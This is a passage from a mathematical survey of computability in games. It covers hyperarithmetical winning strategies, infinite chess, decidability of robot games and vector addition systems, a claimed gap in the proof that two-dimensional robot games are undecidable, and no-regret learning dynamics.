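Tashiro shows that backward induction becomes computable if player 2's penalty is a polynomial in x and y. Once x is fixed, the penalty is a polynomial in y alone, and a program can calculate a limit beyond which no y needs checking. For instance, if the penalty is (y − x)² and x = 7, then y = 0 gives a penalty of 49, and any y above 14 gives a larger one. Tashiro concludes that simple enough rules make the solution playable. Jones's six-move games show that this does not extend to all games with polynomial rules, because players in those games have to allow for several later choices.

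### How uncomputable a strategy can be

With the answers to the halting problem, player II could win Rabin's game by checking whether i is in G, then i + 1, and so on until finding a number outside G. Winning strategies for some other games require much more than these answers.

Logicians rank uncomputable problems in a hierarchy, with the halting problem at the first level. The second level contains the halting problem for programs that can look up answers to the first-level problem, and each later level is built the same way. A set is arithmetical if finitely many levels are enough to compute it. The hyperarithmetical sets include those that can be computed by extending the hierarchy beyond the finite levels, for as long as a computable ordering can number the steps.

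Blass (1972), in *Complexity of winning strategies*, considered games that have computable rules and always end after finitely many moves, though their length may have no fixed limit. He proved that one player always has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy. The proof labels every position with the player who can win from it. A winning player can then always play the smallest number that leads to a position with the same label. The labels must satisfy a few simple conditions. For example, the player to move can win exactly when some move leads to a position that player can win. If two labellings met these conditions but differed at some position, they would also differ at one of the next positions, and so on forever. This is impossible because every game ends and the rules fix the label at the end. Only one labelling therefore meets the conditions, and this uniqueness makes it hyperarithmetical.

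Blass also showed that no level of the hierarchy is high enough for all such games. For any hyperarithmetical set A, he constructed a game in which every winning strategy contains the answers to all questions of the form "is n in A?". It uses a known fact about these sets: for each n, one can find two computable orderings, P and Q, exactly one of which has an infinite descending sequence. If n is in A, it is Q, and otherwise it is P. (The integers have such a sequence, 0, −1, −2, …, but the positive whole numbers do not.)

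The first player chooses n, and the second player says whether n is in A. After a "yes", the second player must list a descending sequence in Q while the first player lists one in P. After a "no", they swap orderings. Whoever gets stuck first loses. If the answer is right, the second player can continue forever and the first player must get stuck. If it is wrong, the first player can continue forever instead. A winning strategy for the second player must therefore give the correct answer for every n, so anyone who had the strategy could use it to compute A.

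### Computable play in infinite chess

In Rabin's game, player II has a winning strategy, but not a computable one. Player I can beat any computable strategy of player II with some opening and final move, while player II can beat any given strategy of player I by playing a single number j. So if both players must use computable strategies, neither has one that beats every strategy the other may use.

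Evans and Hamkins (2013), in *Transfinite game values in infinite chess*, found a similar effect in chess on an infinite board with infinitely many pieces. They describe a position that a program can generate square by square. The game is a draw if both players may use any strategy, but White has a computable strategy that beats every computable strategy of Black.

The position is a tree-shaped maze with walls of bishops and rooks that cannot move. The black king must go up through the channels, and the white king follows to keep it from turning back. At each junction Black chooses between two channels. Some paths eventually lead to dead ends, where White gives checkmate. Others go on forever, and an endless game counts as a draw.

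Evans and Hamkins use a computable tree that has infinite paths, none of which is computable. One standard way to build such a tree starts by numbering the two choices at each junction 0 and 1. At the junction for program e, a choice is wrong if program e halts on input e and outputs that choice. The branch after a wrong choice continues until program e has had enough steps to halt, then ends. Each junction has at least one right choice, so an infinite path exists. But a program that computed such a path would have some number e, and its output for junction e would be the wrong choice.

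Any computable strategy for Black therefore ends in checkmate. In one version of the position, White can move the king back and forth until Black makes a mistake, and can then force mate in four moves. Black's drawing strategy is uncomputable, but it requires less information than a full solution to the halting problem. Evans and Hamkins also describe a position with two such mazes in which, as in Rabin's game, every computable strategy for either player loses to some computable strategy for the other. *Transfinite game values in infinite games* (2021) extends the single-maze result to infinite draughts.

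Bolan and Tsevas (2026) extended these results in *Universality of Infinite Chess* by showing that infinite chess can reproduce any game in which the players take turns naming whole numbers and every win comes after finitely many moves. In their positions, a player names a number by choosing how far to move a bishop along an empty, infinite diagonal. Blass's theorem therefore applies to chess, so for every hyperarithmetical set A, there is a computable position in which every winning strategy can be used to compute A. In another computable position, White has a computable strategy that beats every hyperarithmetical strategy of Black, but Black can force a draw with a strategy that is not hyperarithmetical.

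All these mazes and diagonals require infinitely many pieces. Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht proved in 2012 that with finitely many pieces on the infinite board, an algorithm can decide whether White can force mate within a given number of moves. When Poonen wrote, nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide if White can force mate with no limit on the number of moves.

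## Robot games and the cases that can be decided

In Rabin's game, we know who can win, but no program can play the winning strategy. In robot games, a program can find a winning strategy for Eve whenever she has one, but no algorithm can tell for every game whether she does.

The rules come from *Robot Games*, a short note by Doyen and Rabinovich (2011), who were looking for the simplest games for which nobody knew whether an algorithm could determine the winner. The robot is a point on a grid, starting at a given position. The two players, Adam and Eve, each have a finite list of vectors with whole-number coordinates. In each round, Adam adds a vector from his list to the position, and then Eve adds one from hers. Eve wins if the position is (0, 0) at the end of a round, and Adam wins if this never happens. Both players see everything and can use each vector as often as they like.

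In an example from Niskanen and colleagues, Adam's vectors are (1, 2) and (2, 0), and Eve's are (2, 2) and (1, 4). A round can change the position in four ways:

| | Eve adds (2, 2) | Eve adds (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam adds (1, 2) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) |
| Adam adds (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 4) |

Whatever Adam does, Eve can make each round add (3, 4), so she wins from (−3k, −4k) in k rounds for every positive whole number k.

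Adam wins from every other starting point except the origin, where Eve has already won. For many of these points, there is a short proof using 2x + y. Every entry (x, y) in the table satisfies 2x + y = 10, so each round raises this quantity by 10. From (−3, −3), it starts at −9 and then becomes 1, 11 and so on. It is never 0, so the point never reaches the origin. From (−2, −6), it starts at −10, so Eve could win only in the first round, and Adam can prevent that by adding (2, 0).

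Niskanen also considers the game in which Eve has a third vector, (3, 0). She can then also make any round add (4, 2), by answering (1, 2) with (3, 0) and (2, 0) with (2, 2). This lets her win from (−7, −6), for example, with one round of each kind. More generally, if Eve can win from positions p and q, she can also win from p + q. She first plays as if the game had started at p, which brings the point to q instead of the origin, and then plays her strategy for q.

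### Confirming that Eve can win

An algorithm can find Eve's winning positions by working backwards from the origin. It first lists the positions from which she can force a win in one round. Only finitely many positions are candidates, because some pair of moves must lead from each one to the origin. In the original example, the candidates are (−3, −4), (−2, −6) and (−4, −2), but Eve can force a win in one round only from (−3, −4). The algorithm then looks for positions from which she can force the point into a listed position, and repeats this step as long as necessary.

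If Eve can win from a position, the algorithm eventually lists it, because there is a limit on how long Adam can delay her win. Suppose Eve follows a winning strategy. The possible games form a tree whose branches end where she wins. Adam has finitely many moves, so the tree has finitely many branches at each of his turns. If these games could be arbitrarily long, at least one of Adam's first moves would allow arbitrarily long games, then at least one of his second moves after it, and so on. These moves would form an endless game that Eve never wins, which is impossible because she is following a winning strategy.

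Whether Eve can win is therefore semi-decidable. The search also produces her strategy as a finite table that gives a reply to every move Adam could make before she wins. Player II in Rabin's game cannot use such a table because player I has infinitely many openings.

If Eve cannot win, Adam has a winning strategy, but the search usually does not reveal this. It stops by itself only if the origin is Eve's only winning position. If she has another, its multiples are also winning, so the list never ends. Individual wins for Adam may still have proofs, like the one with 2x + y. But in two dimensions, no algorithm can confirm every win for Adam, just as none can identify every program that never halts. Such an algorithm would make the winner decidable, which Niskanen and colleagues proved impossible.

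Adam's strategy is also harder to find than Eve's. The search can rule out one of his moves by finding that Eve wins after it. If several moves remain, the search may never show which are safe.

### Games on a line

In one dimension, the position is an integer, and an algorithm can always determine the winner. *The Complexity of Robot Games on the Integer Line* (Arul and Reichert, 2013) gives an example in which Adam can add −1 or 3 and Eve can add −1, 0 or 4. Eve wins from −3 in one round by adding 0 if Adam adds 3, and 4 if he adds −1. She also wins from −2. If Adam adds 3, she adds −1 and reaches 0. If he adds −1, she adds 0, which leaves the position at −3, and she wins in the next round.

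Every whole number below −3 is a sum of −2s and −3s, so Eve wins from these too. From −1, Adam adds 3, and the position is at least 1 after Eve's reply. From any positive number, he can keep adding 3, while Eve can subtract at most 1 each time. Eve's winning positions are therefore 0 and every whole number from −2 down.

Arul and Reichert's algorithm does the same for any game on a line. It first finds the numbers from which Eve can win in one round and computes their greatest common divisor d. It then looks for a number that is not a multiple of d and from which Eve can force the point onto a multiple of d already known to be winning. If it finds one, it adds that number to the known winning numbers and replaces d with a smaller divisor, as when −2 reduces d from 3 to 1 in the example. Since d at least halves each time, the search soon ends. If there is no such number, Adam can keep a point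 that is not on a multiple of d from ever reaching one. Eve therefore cannot win from any number that is not a multiple of d, because 0 is a multiple of d.

The algorithm must still determine which multiples of d are winning. If Eve has winning positions on both sides of 0, every multiple of d is winning. If her winning positions are all on one side, the algorithm uses the Frobenius problem, which asks for the largest amount that one cannot pay exactly with given coins. With coins of 6, 10 and 15, this is 29, and one can pay any larger amount. Similarly, Eve wins from every multiple of d beyond some limit on that side. Arul and Reichert use a simple upper bound on this limit, which for the coins would be 15² = 225. Only finitely many numbers lie between 0 and the bound, so the algorithm can decide which of them are winning by searching backwards from 0.

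This may take a very long time, because a vector with 30 digits can give a bound with 60 digits. Arul and Reichert prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p, where n is the length of the input. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has none either.

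Arul and Reichert prove this lower bound by translating countdown games into robot games. In a countdown game, player 1 repeatedly chooses an amount to subtract from a counter, and player 2 chooses the next location on a map from those the amount allows. Player 1 wins if the counter is exactly zero when no further move is possible. A robot game has no map, so they store the location, the counter and the chosen amount in separate groups of base-4 digits of a single number. A player who breaks the rules of the countdown game leaves a wrong digit, which the opponent can exploit to win.

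They hoped that games on a grid would be regular enough for a similar algorithm. In any dimension, sums of Eve's winning positions are also winning. On a line, finitely many winning positions therefore generate all the others as sums, but in the plane, a set of grid points can be closed under addition without being generated by finitely many of its points. For example, the grid points with x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 are closed under addition, but none of (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), … is a sum of other points in the set.

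Some two-dimensional robot games must have winning positions that no finite list generates. If a finite list always generated them, an algorithm could try one list after another until it found one that passed two tests. First, Eve must be able to win from every position on the list, which the backward search can confirm. Second, from every position that the list does not generate, Adam must have a move that stops Eve from reaching a generated one in that round. The second test involves only addition and comparison of whole numbers, and an algorithm can decide all statements of this kind. The algorithm would therefore decide every two-dimensional game, contradicting the theorem of Niskanen and colleagues.

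### Moves, memory and dimensions

Robot games are much easier to decide when each player has only two vectors. Niskanen (2015), in *On Robot Games of Degree Two*, presented a proof, joint with Vesa Halava and Igor Potapov, that an algorithm can determine the winner of these games in polynomial time in any dimension. In his thesis, Niskanen gives a short test: Eve wins if she can make every round add the same vector s and the starting position is −ks for some whole number k ≥ 0; otherwise Adam wins.

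This test is correct for the example with (3, 4), but it misses some of Eve's wins when all four possible changes in a round lie on one line through the origin. Suppose Adam can add 0 or 1 and Eve can add 1 or 2. Eve can make every round add 2, so the test finds wins only from 0, −2, −4 and so on. But she also wins from −3. If Adam adds 1, she adds 2 and reaches 0, and if he adds 0, she adds 1 and reaches −2. These exceptions follow a simple pattern that an algorithm can check quickly, so the polynomial-time result still holds. Niskanen notes that the method does not extend even to three moves per player. The known undecidable games in two dimensions are much larger, with 8 moves for Adam and at least 2,083 for Eve.

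Giving the players control states makes the problem harder. A player has a different list of vectors in each state, and each move also determines the next state. *Robot Games with States in Dimension One* (Niskanen, 2016) showed that determining the winner on a line is then EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is defined like EXPTIME, but with a limit of 2^p(n) on memory instead of time. The problem remains EXPSPACE-complete even if only Eve has control states. If only Adam has them, and he can never return to a state after leaving it, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, as it is without states.

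The problem becomes easier again if Adam is removed by making 0 his only vector. The order of Eve's moves then does not matter, so she only needs to find how many times to use each vector. Doyen and Rabinovich first wrote that linear programming solves this in polynomial time, but the 2013 version of their note no longer mentions polynomial time. Eve must use each vector a whole number of times, and Arul and Reichert proved that the problem is NP-complete even on a line, as is the problem of deciding Jones's two-move polynomial games.

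| Game | Determining the winner | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves per player, any dimension | Polynomial time | Niskanen, with Halava and Potapov |
| One dimension, Eve alone | NP-complete | Arul and Reichert |
| One dimension | EXPTIME-complete | Arul and Reichert |
| One dimension, with control states | EXPSPACE-complete | Niskanen |
| Two dimensions | Undecidable | Niskanen and colleagues |
| Three dimensions | Undecidable | Reichert's doctoral thesis |

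Researchers proved undecidability for higher dimensions first. A game in the plane is also a three-dimensional game whose third coordinate is always 0, so undecidability in two dimensions implies undecidability in three, but not the reverse. In their 2011 note, Doyen and Rabinovich credit Yaron Velner with proofs for nine or more dimensions, and for three or more if Eve has control states. Six extra dimensions could replace her states. Reichert's thesis then proved undecidability for three dimensions without states, which left only the plane open. The peer-reviewed *On decidability and complexity of low-dimensional robot games* (2019) contains the theorem about the plane and the result on control states in one dimension.

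### Counters that may not go below zero

We can also treat the coordinates of a robot game as counters. In many related models, the counters cannot go below zero because they count things such as waiting messages or available resources. The standard one-player model is a vector addition system with states (VASS), in which each move adds a vector to the counters and changes the state.

The order of moves now matters. From 1, we can reach 0 by adding 2 and then −3, but starting with −3 would take the counter to −2. *Integer Reachability in Data VASS* (Guttenberg, Kamiński and Lasota, 2026) points out that reachability in a VASS reduces to integer linear programming when the counters may be negative. If the counters must stay nonnegative, reachability is still decidable, as Mayr proved in 1981, but *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (2026) describes it as Ackermann-complete.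 The time needed to solve an Ackermann-complete problem grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Guttenberg and colleagues study an extension in which moves can also compare pieces of data for equality. They prove that reachability is decidable for this extension if the counters may be negative. The question is still open for non-negative counters.

With an opponent, reachability becomes undecidable for two non-negative counters if Eve must bring both to zero at a particular vertex of a graph. Niskanen and colleagues cite proofs of this that predate their own theorem. In those games, the graph stores the state of the simulated machine, whereas a robot game can store it only in the position. The problem is decidable again for some less specific targets that Eve may reach at any vertex, and with two counters it can then be solved in polynomial time.

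In an energy game, Eve tries to keep every counter, which might represent fuel or battery charge, from going below zero. According to Niskanen's thesis, determining whether she can do so from a given starting supply is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the problem is decidable for any number of counters but takes doubly exponential time. It helps that extra supplies never hurt Eve, since a strategy that works from one starting supply also works from any larger one. In a robot game, she has to reach (0, 0) exactly, so a strategy that wins from one position may miss the origin from one step away.

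## Why two-dimensional robot games cannot be decided

Niskanen and colleagues translate two-counter machines into games to show that no algorithm can determine the winner of every two-dimensional robot game. For each machine, they aim to build a game that Eve can win if and only if the machine brings both counters back to zero after its first step. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether this happens.

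The translation has to reproduce a machine's internal state and its ability to test whether a counter is zero in a game that has only a position, which the players change by adding vectors. In the first stage of the proof, Eve has control states, and Adam has a move to punish her for misreporting a zero. The second stage encodes the states in the digits of the position.

The first stage is sound and proves undecidability for games in which Eve has control states. The second stage, in both the 2016 paper and Niskanen's 2018 thesis, has a gap that lets Eve win some games she should lose. Undecidability for games without states is therefore less certain than the published theorem suggests.

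### Counters, flags and challenges

Suppose the machine's counters c and d hold x and y. The position in the game is then (4x, y). Eve runs the machine by adding a vector for each instruction:

| Machine's step | Eve adds |
|---|---|
| add 1 to c | (4, 0) |
| subtract 1 from c | (−4, 0) |
| add 1 to d | (0, 1) |
| subtract 1 from d | (0, −1) |
| find that c or d is zero | (0, 0) |

Eve's control state records the machine's state and two flags, one for each counter. A flag is + if the counter is supposed to be positive and 0 if it is supposed to be zero. When the machine tests a counter, Eve must take the exit that subtracts 1 if the flag is + and the exit for zero if the flag is 0.

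Adding 1 to a counter always sets its flag to +. After subtracting 1, Eve chooses the new flag herself because the counter may or may not have reached zero, and she can lie about a counter only at this step.

Adam has two moves. He can pass by adding (0, 0) or challenge by adding (1, 0).

Eve also has four emptying states, one for each pair of flags: ++, +0, 0+ and 00. From any ordinary state, she can add (−1, 0) and enter the emptying state with the same flags. In each later round, she subtracts one unit from every counter whose flag is +. If Adam has just challenged, she also subtracts his 1. In the emptying state +0, for example, she adds (−4, 0) after a pass and (−5, 0) after a challenge. She can change a + to a 0 when its counter runs out, but she can never change it back.

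Eve wins if the position is (0, 0) after her move, whatever her state. Both counters are zero before the machine's first step, so the game starts after that step.

According to Niskanen, this construction first appeared in Reichert's thesis. Earlier proofs for games on graphs could let Adam's moves determine which vertex Eve reached. Here Eve's state depends only on her own moves, so Adam can influence her only through the position.

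### Three ways to play one game

A machine that adds 1 to c and then subtracts it is too short to show a harmful lie. The game would start at (4, 0), and Eve would win by adding (−4, 0) in the first round. The following machine does each step twice:

- s0: add 1 to c and go to s1.
- s1: add 1 to c and go to s2.
- s2: if c is positive, subtract 1 from it and go to s3; if c is zero, halt.
- s3: if c is positive, subtract 1 from it and halt; if c is zero, halt.

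The game starts at (4, 0), with Eve in state s1 and flags +0. If she is honest and Adam always passes, she wins in three rounds:

| Adam adds | Eve adds | Eve's new state | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 0) | s2, flags +0 | (8, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | s3, flags +0 | (4, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | halt, flags 00 | (0, 0) |

Now suppose that Adam challenges in the second round, although Eve's flags are true:

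| Adam adds | Eve adds | Eve's new state | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 0) | s2, flags +0 | (8, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | emptying +0 | (8, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | emptying +0 | (4, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−5, 0) | emptying 00 | (0, 0) |

If Adam makes a wrong challenge, Eve can reach the origin regardless of what the machine does. If the counters hold x and y at that point, she wins within 1 + max(x, y) rounds, including the round of the challenge, even if Adam makes further challenges.

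Finally, suppose Eve lies. In the second round she correctly subtracts 4 from (8, 0), but enters s3 with flags 00. These flags indicate that c is zero, but the position is (4, 0). Adam challenges, which changes the position to (5, 0). If Eve answers with (−1, 0), she returns to (4, 0), but because of her flags she enters the emptying state 00, where she can subtract at most 1 per round. Adam challenges in every round, so the first coordinate never falls below 4 after her move.

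Eve has no reason to lie in this game because she can win honestly. But if the machine would run forever, she could falsely claim that a counter is zero and reach instructions that empty the counters, so Adam's challenge has to prevent this.

### Why the challenge works

Eve must answer the challenge with (−1, 0) because of how her moves affect the first coordinate's remainder modulo 4. Moves that simulate the machine change the coordinate by a multiple of 4, and her other moves change it by a multiple of 4 or by 1 less than a multiple of 4. Each of her moves therefore either leaves the remainder unchanged or lowers it by 1.

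Once the remainder is 1, 2 or 3 after Eve's move, Adam can stop it from ever being 0 after one of her moves:

| Remainder | Adam adds | New remainder | After Eve's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 or 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 or 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 or 2 |

The origin has remainder 0, so Eve can no longer win. She loses if she ignores a challenge, which leaves a remainder of 1, or if she enters an emptying state when Adam has passed, which leaves a remainder of 3. In conference slides, Niskanen and colleagues give an example of a needless emptying move, from (8, 0) to (7, 0).

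Multiplying c by 2 would not be enough for this defence to work, because Eve could get from an odd number back to an even one. She would subtract 1 if Adam passed and leave the parity unchanged if he challenged.

Eve must therefore answer a challenge by entering the emptying state that matches her flags. If a flag is false, that state is the wrong one:

- If c is positive and its flag is 0, she can only cancel Adam's challenges. He keeps challenging, and the first coordinate stays positive.
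- If c is zero and its flag is +, her next move makes the first coordinate negative. None of her remaining moves can raise it, so Adam passes from then on.
- If d is positive and its flag is 0, her remaining moves never change the second coordinate.
- If d is zero and its flag is +, her next move makes the second coordinate −1, and no later move can raise it.

The challenge changes only the first coordinate but tests both flags. If both counters are zero, a false flag makes no difference, because Eve has already won.

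If the machine brings both counters back to zero, Eve wins by simulating it correctly and countering any challenge. If it never does, Adam wins by passing until she simulates a step incorrectly or makes a needless emptying move. Therefore, no algorithm can determine the winner of every two-dimensional robot game in which Eve has control states, even if Adam's only moves are (0, 0) and (1, 0).

### Writing the state into the position

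To remove the control states, Niskanen and colleagues number them and store the current number in the second coordinate. The emptying state 00 has number 0, and the m ordinary states have numbers 1 to m. The other three emptying states have two copies each, with numbers m + 1 to m + 6. Let n = m + 7. If Eve is in state i and the counters hold x and y, the position is

(4x, 4 · 8^n · y + 8^i − 1).

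To go from state i to state j, Eve adds 8^j − 8^i to the second coordinate, along with any change to the counters. When she enters the emptying state 00, the last two terms of the position become 8^0 − 1 = 0, so the state no longer contributes to the position.

Each emptying state has two copies because a move from a state to itself would add 8^i − 8^i = 0 to the state digits. Niskanen points out that Eve could then use this move in any state to change the counters. Instead, she alternates between the two copies.

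For example, suppose Eve has three ordinary states. Then n = 10, and one unit of d is worth 4 · 8^10 = 4,294,967,296. If she is in state 1 with c = 1 and d = 0, the position is (4, 7). If the move from state 1 to state 2 adds 1 to c, its vector is (4, 56), and it takes her to (8, 63). If the move from state 2 to state 3 adds 1 to d, its vector is (0, 4,294,967,744), and it takes her to (8, 4,294,967,807). The second coordinate is now one unit of d plus 8^3 − 1.

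### Two ways to cheat

The game no longer stops Eve from using a move that belongs to another state. In the example, she could use the move from state 2 to state 3 while she is still in state 1. The part of the second coordinate that records the state would then be

8^3 − 8^2 + 8^1 − 1 = 455.

Legal moves would have left 7, 63 or 511 in the state digits. The term −8^2 shows that she left state 2 without having been in it. But if there is also a move from state 3 to state 2, she can use it next and return the state digits to 7. She has then changed the counters with two illegal moves that can no longer be detected from the position.

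She can also cheat by using carries. Adding 8^i eight times has the same effect as adding 8^(i+1) once, so repeated moves into one state can look like a single move into another.

To catch such cheating, Adam has six new moves called state checks, one for each copy of an emptying state. The check for number k subtracts 8^n + 5 · 8^k from the second coordinate. For each check, Eve has defence moves that cancel it and take her from an ordinary state to a matching emptying state.

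If Adam makes a check when Eve has been honest, she wins much as she did after a wrong challenge. Suppose the position is (4, 7) and state 1 has flags +0. The check for state 9 subtracts 1,744,830,464 from the second coordinate, so the position becomes (4, −1,744,830,457). Eve cancels the check and replaces 8^1 with 8^7, where 7 is the number of an emptying state +0, which changes the position to (4, 2,097,151). In the next round, she cancels Adam's move, subtracts 4 from the first coordinate and enters the emptying state 00, which brings the position to (0, 0).

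The factor of 4 in 4 · 8^n is meant to force this answer. A check removes one unit of 8^n, and a defence move restores it. If Eve does not answer a check, or makes a defence move without one, the number of units is no longer a multiple of 4. Adam then tries to keep it that way, using the remainder argument from the first stage with the signs reversed. Niskanen's thesis adds a case that the 2016 proof omits, in which Eve makes an emptying move too early without cancelling a check, leaving a −1 in the digit of an emptying state.

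When Eve uses a move from the wrong state, she also leaves a −1 in a digit. Adam is then supposed to make checks in every round. Eve has to answer each check, and no defence move adds to the digit of an ordinary state. According to the proof, the −1 can therefore never disappear, so Eve can never reach the origin.

### A gap in the second stage

This conclusion overlooks carries from the lowest digit. The following counterexample is our own. It uses the moves that let Eve finish the game when both counters are zero. If z is the number of an ordinary state with flags 00, she can move from z to the emptying state 00 and, in the same move, cancel whatever Adam has just added. She has such a move for a pass, for a challenge and for each of the six checks. She can therefore make the total change in any round exactly

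(0, −8^z + 1).

Eve can also do this when she is in another state. Each time she does, she adds 1 to the lowest digit, and eight of these 1s carry into the next digit. Adam's checks do not prevent this, because she cancels each one exactly.

Suppose a machine has two states that take turns adding 1 to d forever. The counters never return to zero, so Adam should win. But Eve can lower the second coordinate by exactly 7 in every round, whatever Adam does, if state number 1 has flags 00.

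She begins by simulating the machine honestly until d = 7. If Adam challenges or checks her before then, she empties the counters and wins. Otherwise, she is in some state i at the position

(0, 28 · 8^n + 8^i − 1).

Both 28 · 8^n and 8^i − 1 are multiples of 7. She can now subtract 7 in every round and reach the origin after

4 · 8^n + (8^i − 1)/7

rounds. This machine has eight ordinary states once the flags are included, so n = 15, and the game takes about 140 trillion rounds. But Eve has a winning strategy in a game that the proof assigns to Adam.

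Renumbering the states does not solve the problem. If the state with flags 00 has number z, Eve can subtract 8^z − 1 in every round. This number is odd, so it shares no factor with 4 · 8^n. For some values of d, the second coordinate is therefore a multiple of 8^z − 1, and since d keeps growing, the machine eventually reaches such a value.

### Can another encoding work?

The counterexample uses particular finishing moves, but there is a more general obstacle. Without control states, as we saw, Eve can win from p + q whenever she can win from both p and q. This rule does not apply to the first stage, because Eve would also have to be in the right control state when she started on q.

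Suppose that another encoding represents counters x and y in state i by the position

x·a + y·b + e_i,

where a, b and e_i are fixed vectors with whole-number coordinates, and a and b are not parallel. Suppose also that Eve can win from the emptying state ++ whenever both counters are positive, as she must be able to do after a wrong challenge. Let N be the area of the parallelogram with sides a and b. Then N times any grid vector is a whole-number combination of a and b.

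If we add N of these emptying positions, their state vectors add up to such a combination, so the sum looks like a position with counters and no state. By choosing the counters in the N positions, we can produce every sufficiently large pair of totals, and Eve can win from all of these sums. If she can win from just one position in state i, we can add that position to each sum, so she can win in state i whenever both counters are large enough.

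A universal machine behaves differently. When it multiplies a stored number by 2, it empties one counter while filling the other, so both can be very large halfway through. Even then, whether the machine later halts depends on the program. Therefore, no choice of numbers lets an encoding of this kind reproduce all of the machine's runs.

*On decidability and complexity of low-dimensional robot games*, the peer-reviewed journal version, also states that two-dimensional games without states are undecidable. Its proof can be correct only if it avoids both problems. If it doesn't, the question that Doyen and Rabinovich asked in 2011 remains open until someone finds another proof. The argument that some two-dimensional games have winning positions that no finite list can generate also depends on the undecidability theorem.

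The undecidability result for matrix games, in which the players multiply a vector by matrices instead of adding to it, also depends on the result for robot games. Niskanen and colleagues turn the move (x, y) into the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (x, 1, y) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the row vector (u, 1, v) by this matrix gives (u + x, 1, v + y), so the matrix game reproduces the robot game exactly. This translation is correct, but it proves the matrix game undecidable only if the robot game has already been proved undecidable.

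The general obstacle does not affect Reichert's theorem about three-dimensional games in the same way, because in three dimensions the state can have its own coordinate, so adding positions together cannot turn a state into extra units of a counter.

### The number of moves and a universal game

The 2016 paper also counts the moves in its construction. Adam has eight: the pass, the challenge and the six state checks. If the original machine has m states, not counting flags, Eve has at most 58m + 227 moves. Niskanen and colleagues cite Ivan Korec's universal machine with 32 instructions, which gives

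58 · 32 + 227 = 2,083.

This is the source of the claim that the problem is undecidable when Eve has at least 2,083 moves and Adam has 8. Because these numbers come from the second stage, they depend on a repair of the proof. Even if the claim is correct, there is a wide gap between these numbers and the two-move games that Niskanen and his co-authors showed to be decidable. In their slides, Niskanen and colleagues list better bounds on the number of moves as future work.

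They also ask whether there is a universal robot game, in which the lists of moves would stay fixed and the starting position would encode the program.

If Eve has control states, the first stage already provides a universal game. We can alter a universal two-counter machine so that both counters are zero only when it halts. The altered machine gives fixed lists of moves for Adam and Eve, and the program determines only the starting values of the counters. An algorithm that determined the winner from every starting position would therefore solve the halting problem.

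For games without states, the move count makes the question look easier than it is. The count uses a fixed universal machine, so the program must be in the starting position, since instructions for loading it would add moves. But the general obstacle rules out universal games that encode the machine in the way described above, so a universal game without states would have to compute in some other way.

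### An unknown winner and an unplayable strategy

We need only the games from the first stage to make a comparison with Rabin's game. In each of them, whichever player can win has a computable winning strategy, and we can write it down without knowing who that player is.

Eve simulates the machine correctly as long as Adam passes. If he challenges, she enters the matching emptying state and empties the counters. A program can play this strategy by looking up the next instruction and keeping track of the counters.

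Adam's program looks at the position and Eve's state after each of her moves:

1. If the first coordinate is not a multiple of 4, it challenges when the remainder is 1 or 2 and passes when it is 3.
2. If the first coordinate is a multiple of 4 and Eve is in an ordinary state, it challenges when one of her flags is false and passes otherwise.
3. If the first coordinate is a multiple of 4 and Eve is in an emptying state, it challenges when her flag for c is 0 and passes otherwise.

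Eve's program wins against every play by Adam if the machine brings both counters back to zero; otherwise, Adam's program wins against every play by Eve. Neither program has to predict what the machine will do, but no algorithm can determine, for every machine, which of the two programs wins.

The players may not find out whether Eve can win by playing the game either. As long as Eve simulates the machine correctly and Adam passes, their moves only reproduce the machine's run, and playing longer cannot show that its counters will never both return to zero.

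We already know that player II can win Rabin's game, so an infallible adviser who named the winner of any game would not help us find a safe reply. In the robot games of the first stage, the same adviser would tell us who wins, which no algorithm can compute, and the two programs could already do the rest.

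## Undecidable questions about agents that learn and plan

In Rabin's game and in robot games, both players know the rules and see the whole position. Economists, engineers and machine-learning researchers also study agents that must learn from experience, act on incomplete information or work with partners they cannot observe. Several basic questions about these agents are also undecidable. One proof, like Moore's, relies on infinitely precise quantities, but others need only finitely many states and some information hidden from an agent.

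### Learning in matrix games

The replicator dynamics is a standard model of gradual adjustment. Each member of a large population uses one of m strategies, and members meet at random. Let x_i be the share of the population that uses strategy i, and let A be a table whose entry A_ij is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. Strategy i then earns (Ax)_i on average, and the population as a whole earns xᵀAx. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less:

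dx_i/dt = x_i((Ax)_i − xᵀAx).

Suppose half of a population playing rock–paper–scissors plays rock, a third plays paper and a sixth plays scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper earns 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, rock and scissors each earn −1/6, and the average is 0. Paper therefore spreads, which later raises the payoff of scissors above the average, and the shares cycle forever.

The same equation describes two players who learn by playing each other, if they have the same payoffs and start with the same strategy. Here x_i is the probability that a player chooses strategy i. Such learning has "no regret", which means that each player's long-run average payoff is at least what any single strategy would have earned against the same opponent. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved that replicator dynamics can nevertheless approximate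 essentially any smooth dynamical system, including the Lorenz system, the standard example of the butterfly effect.

For their next paper, *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), the same three researchers needed an exact copy of a computing system, because an approximation that eventually drifts away cannot settle a question about unlimited time. They started from a Turing complete flow that Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas had built on a 17-dimensional sphere, using polynomial equations of degree 58.

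A small example of our own shows how polynomial equations become a game. Take

dx/dt = x(1 − x²)

for positive x, and let m = x². Then dm/dt = 2m(1 − m), so the growth rate of m, which is 2(1 − m), is linear in m. The same trick works for several variables. If we treat every product that appears in the growth rates as a new variable, the growth rates of the new variables are always linear.

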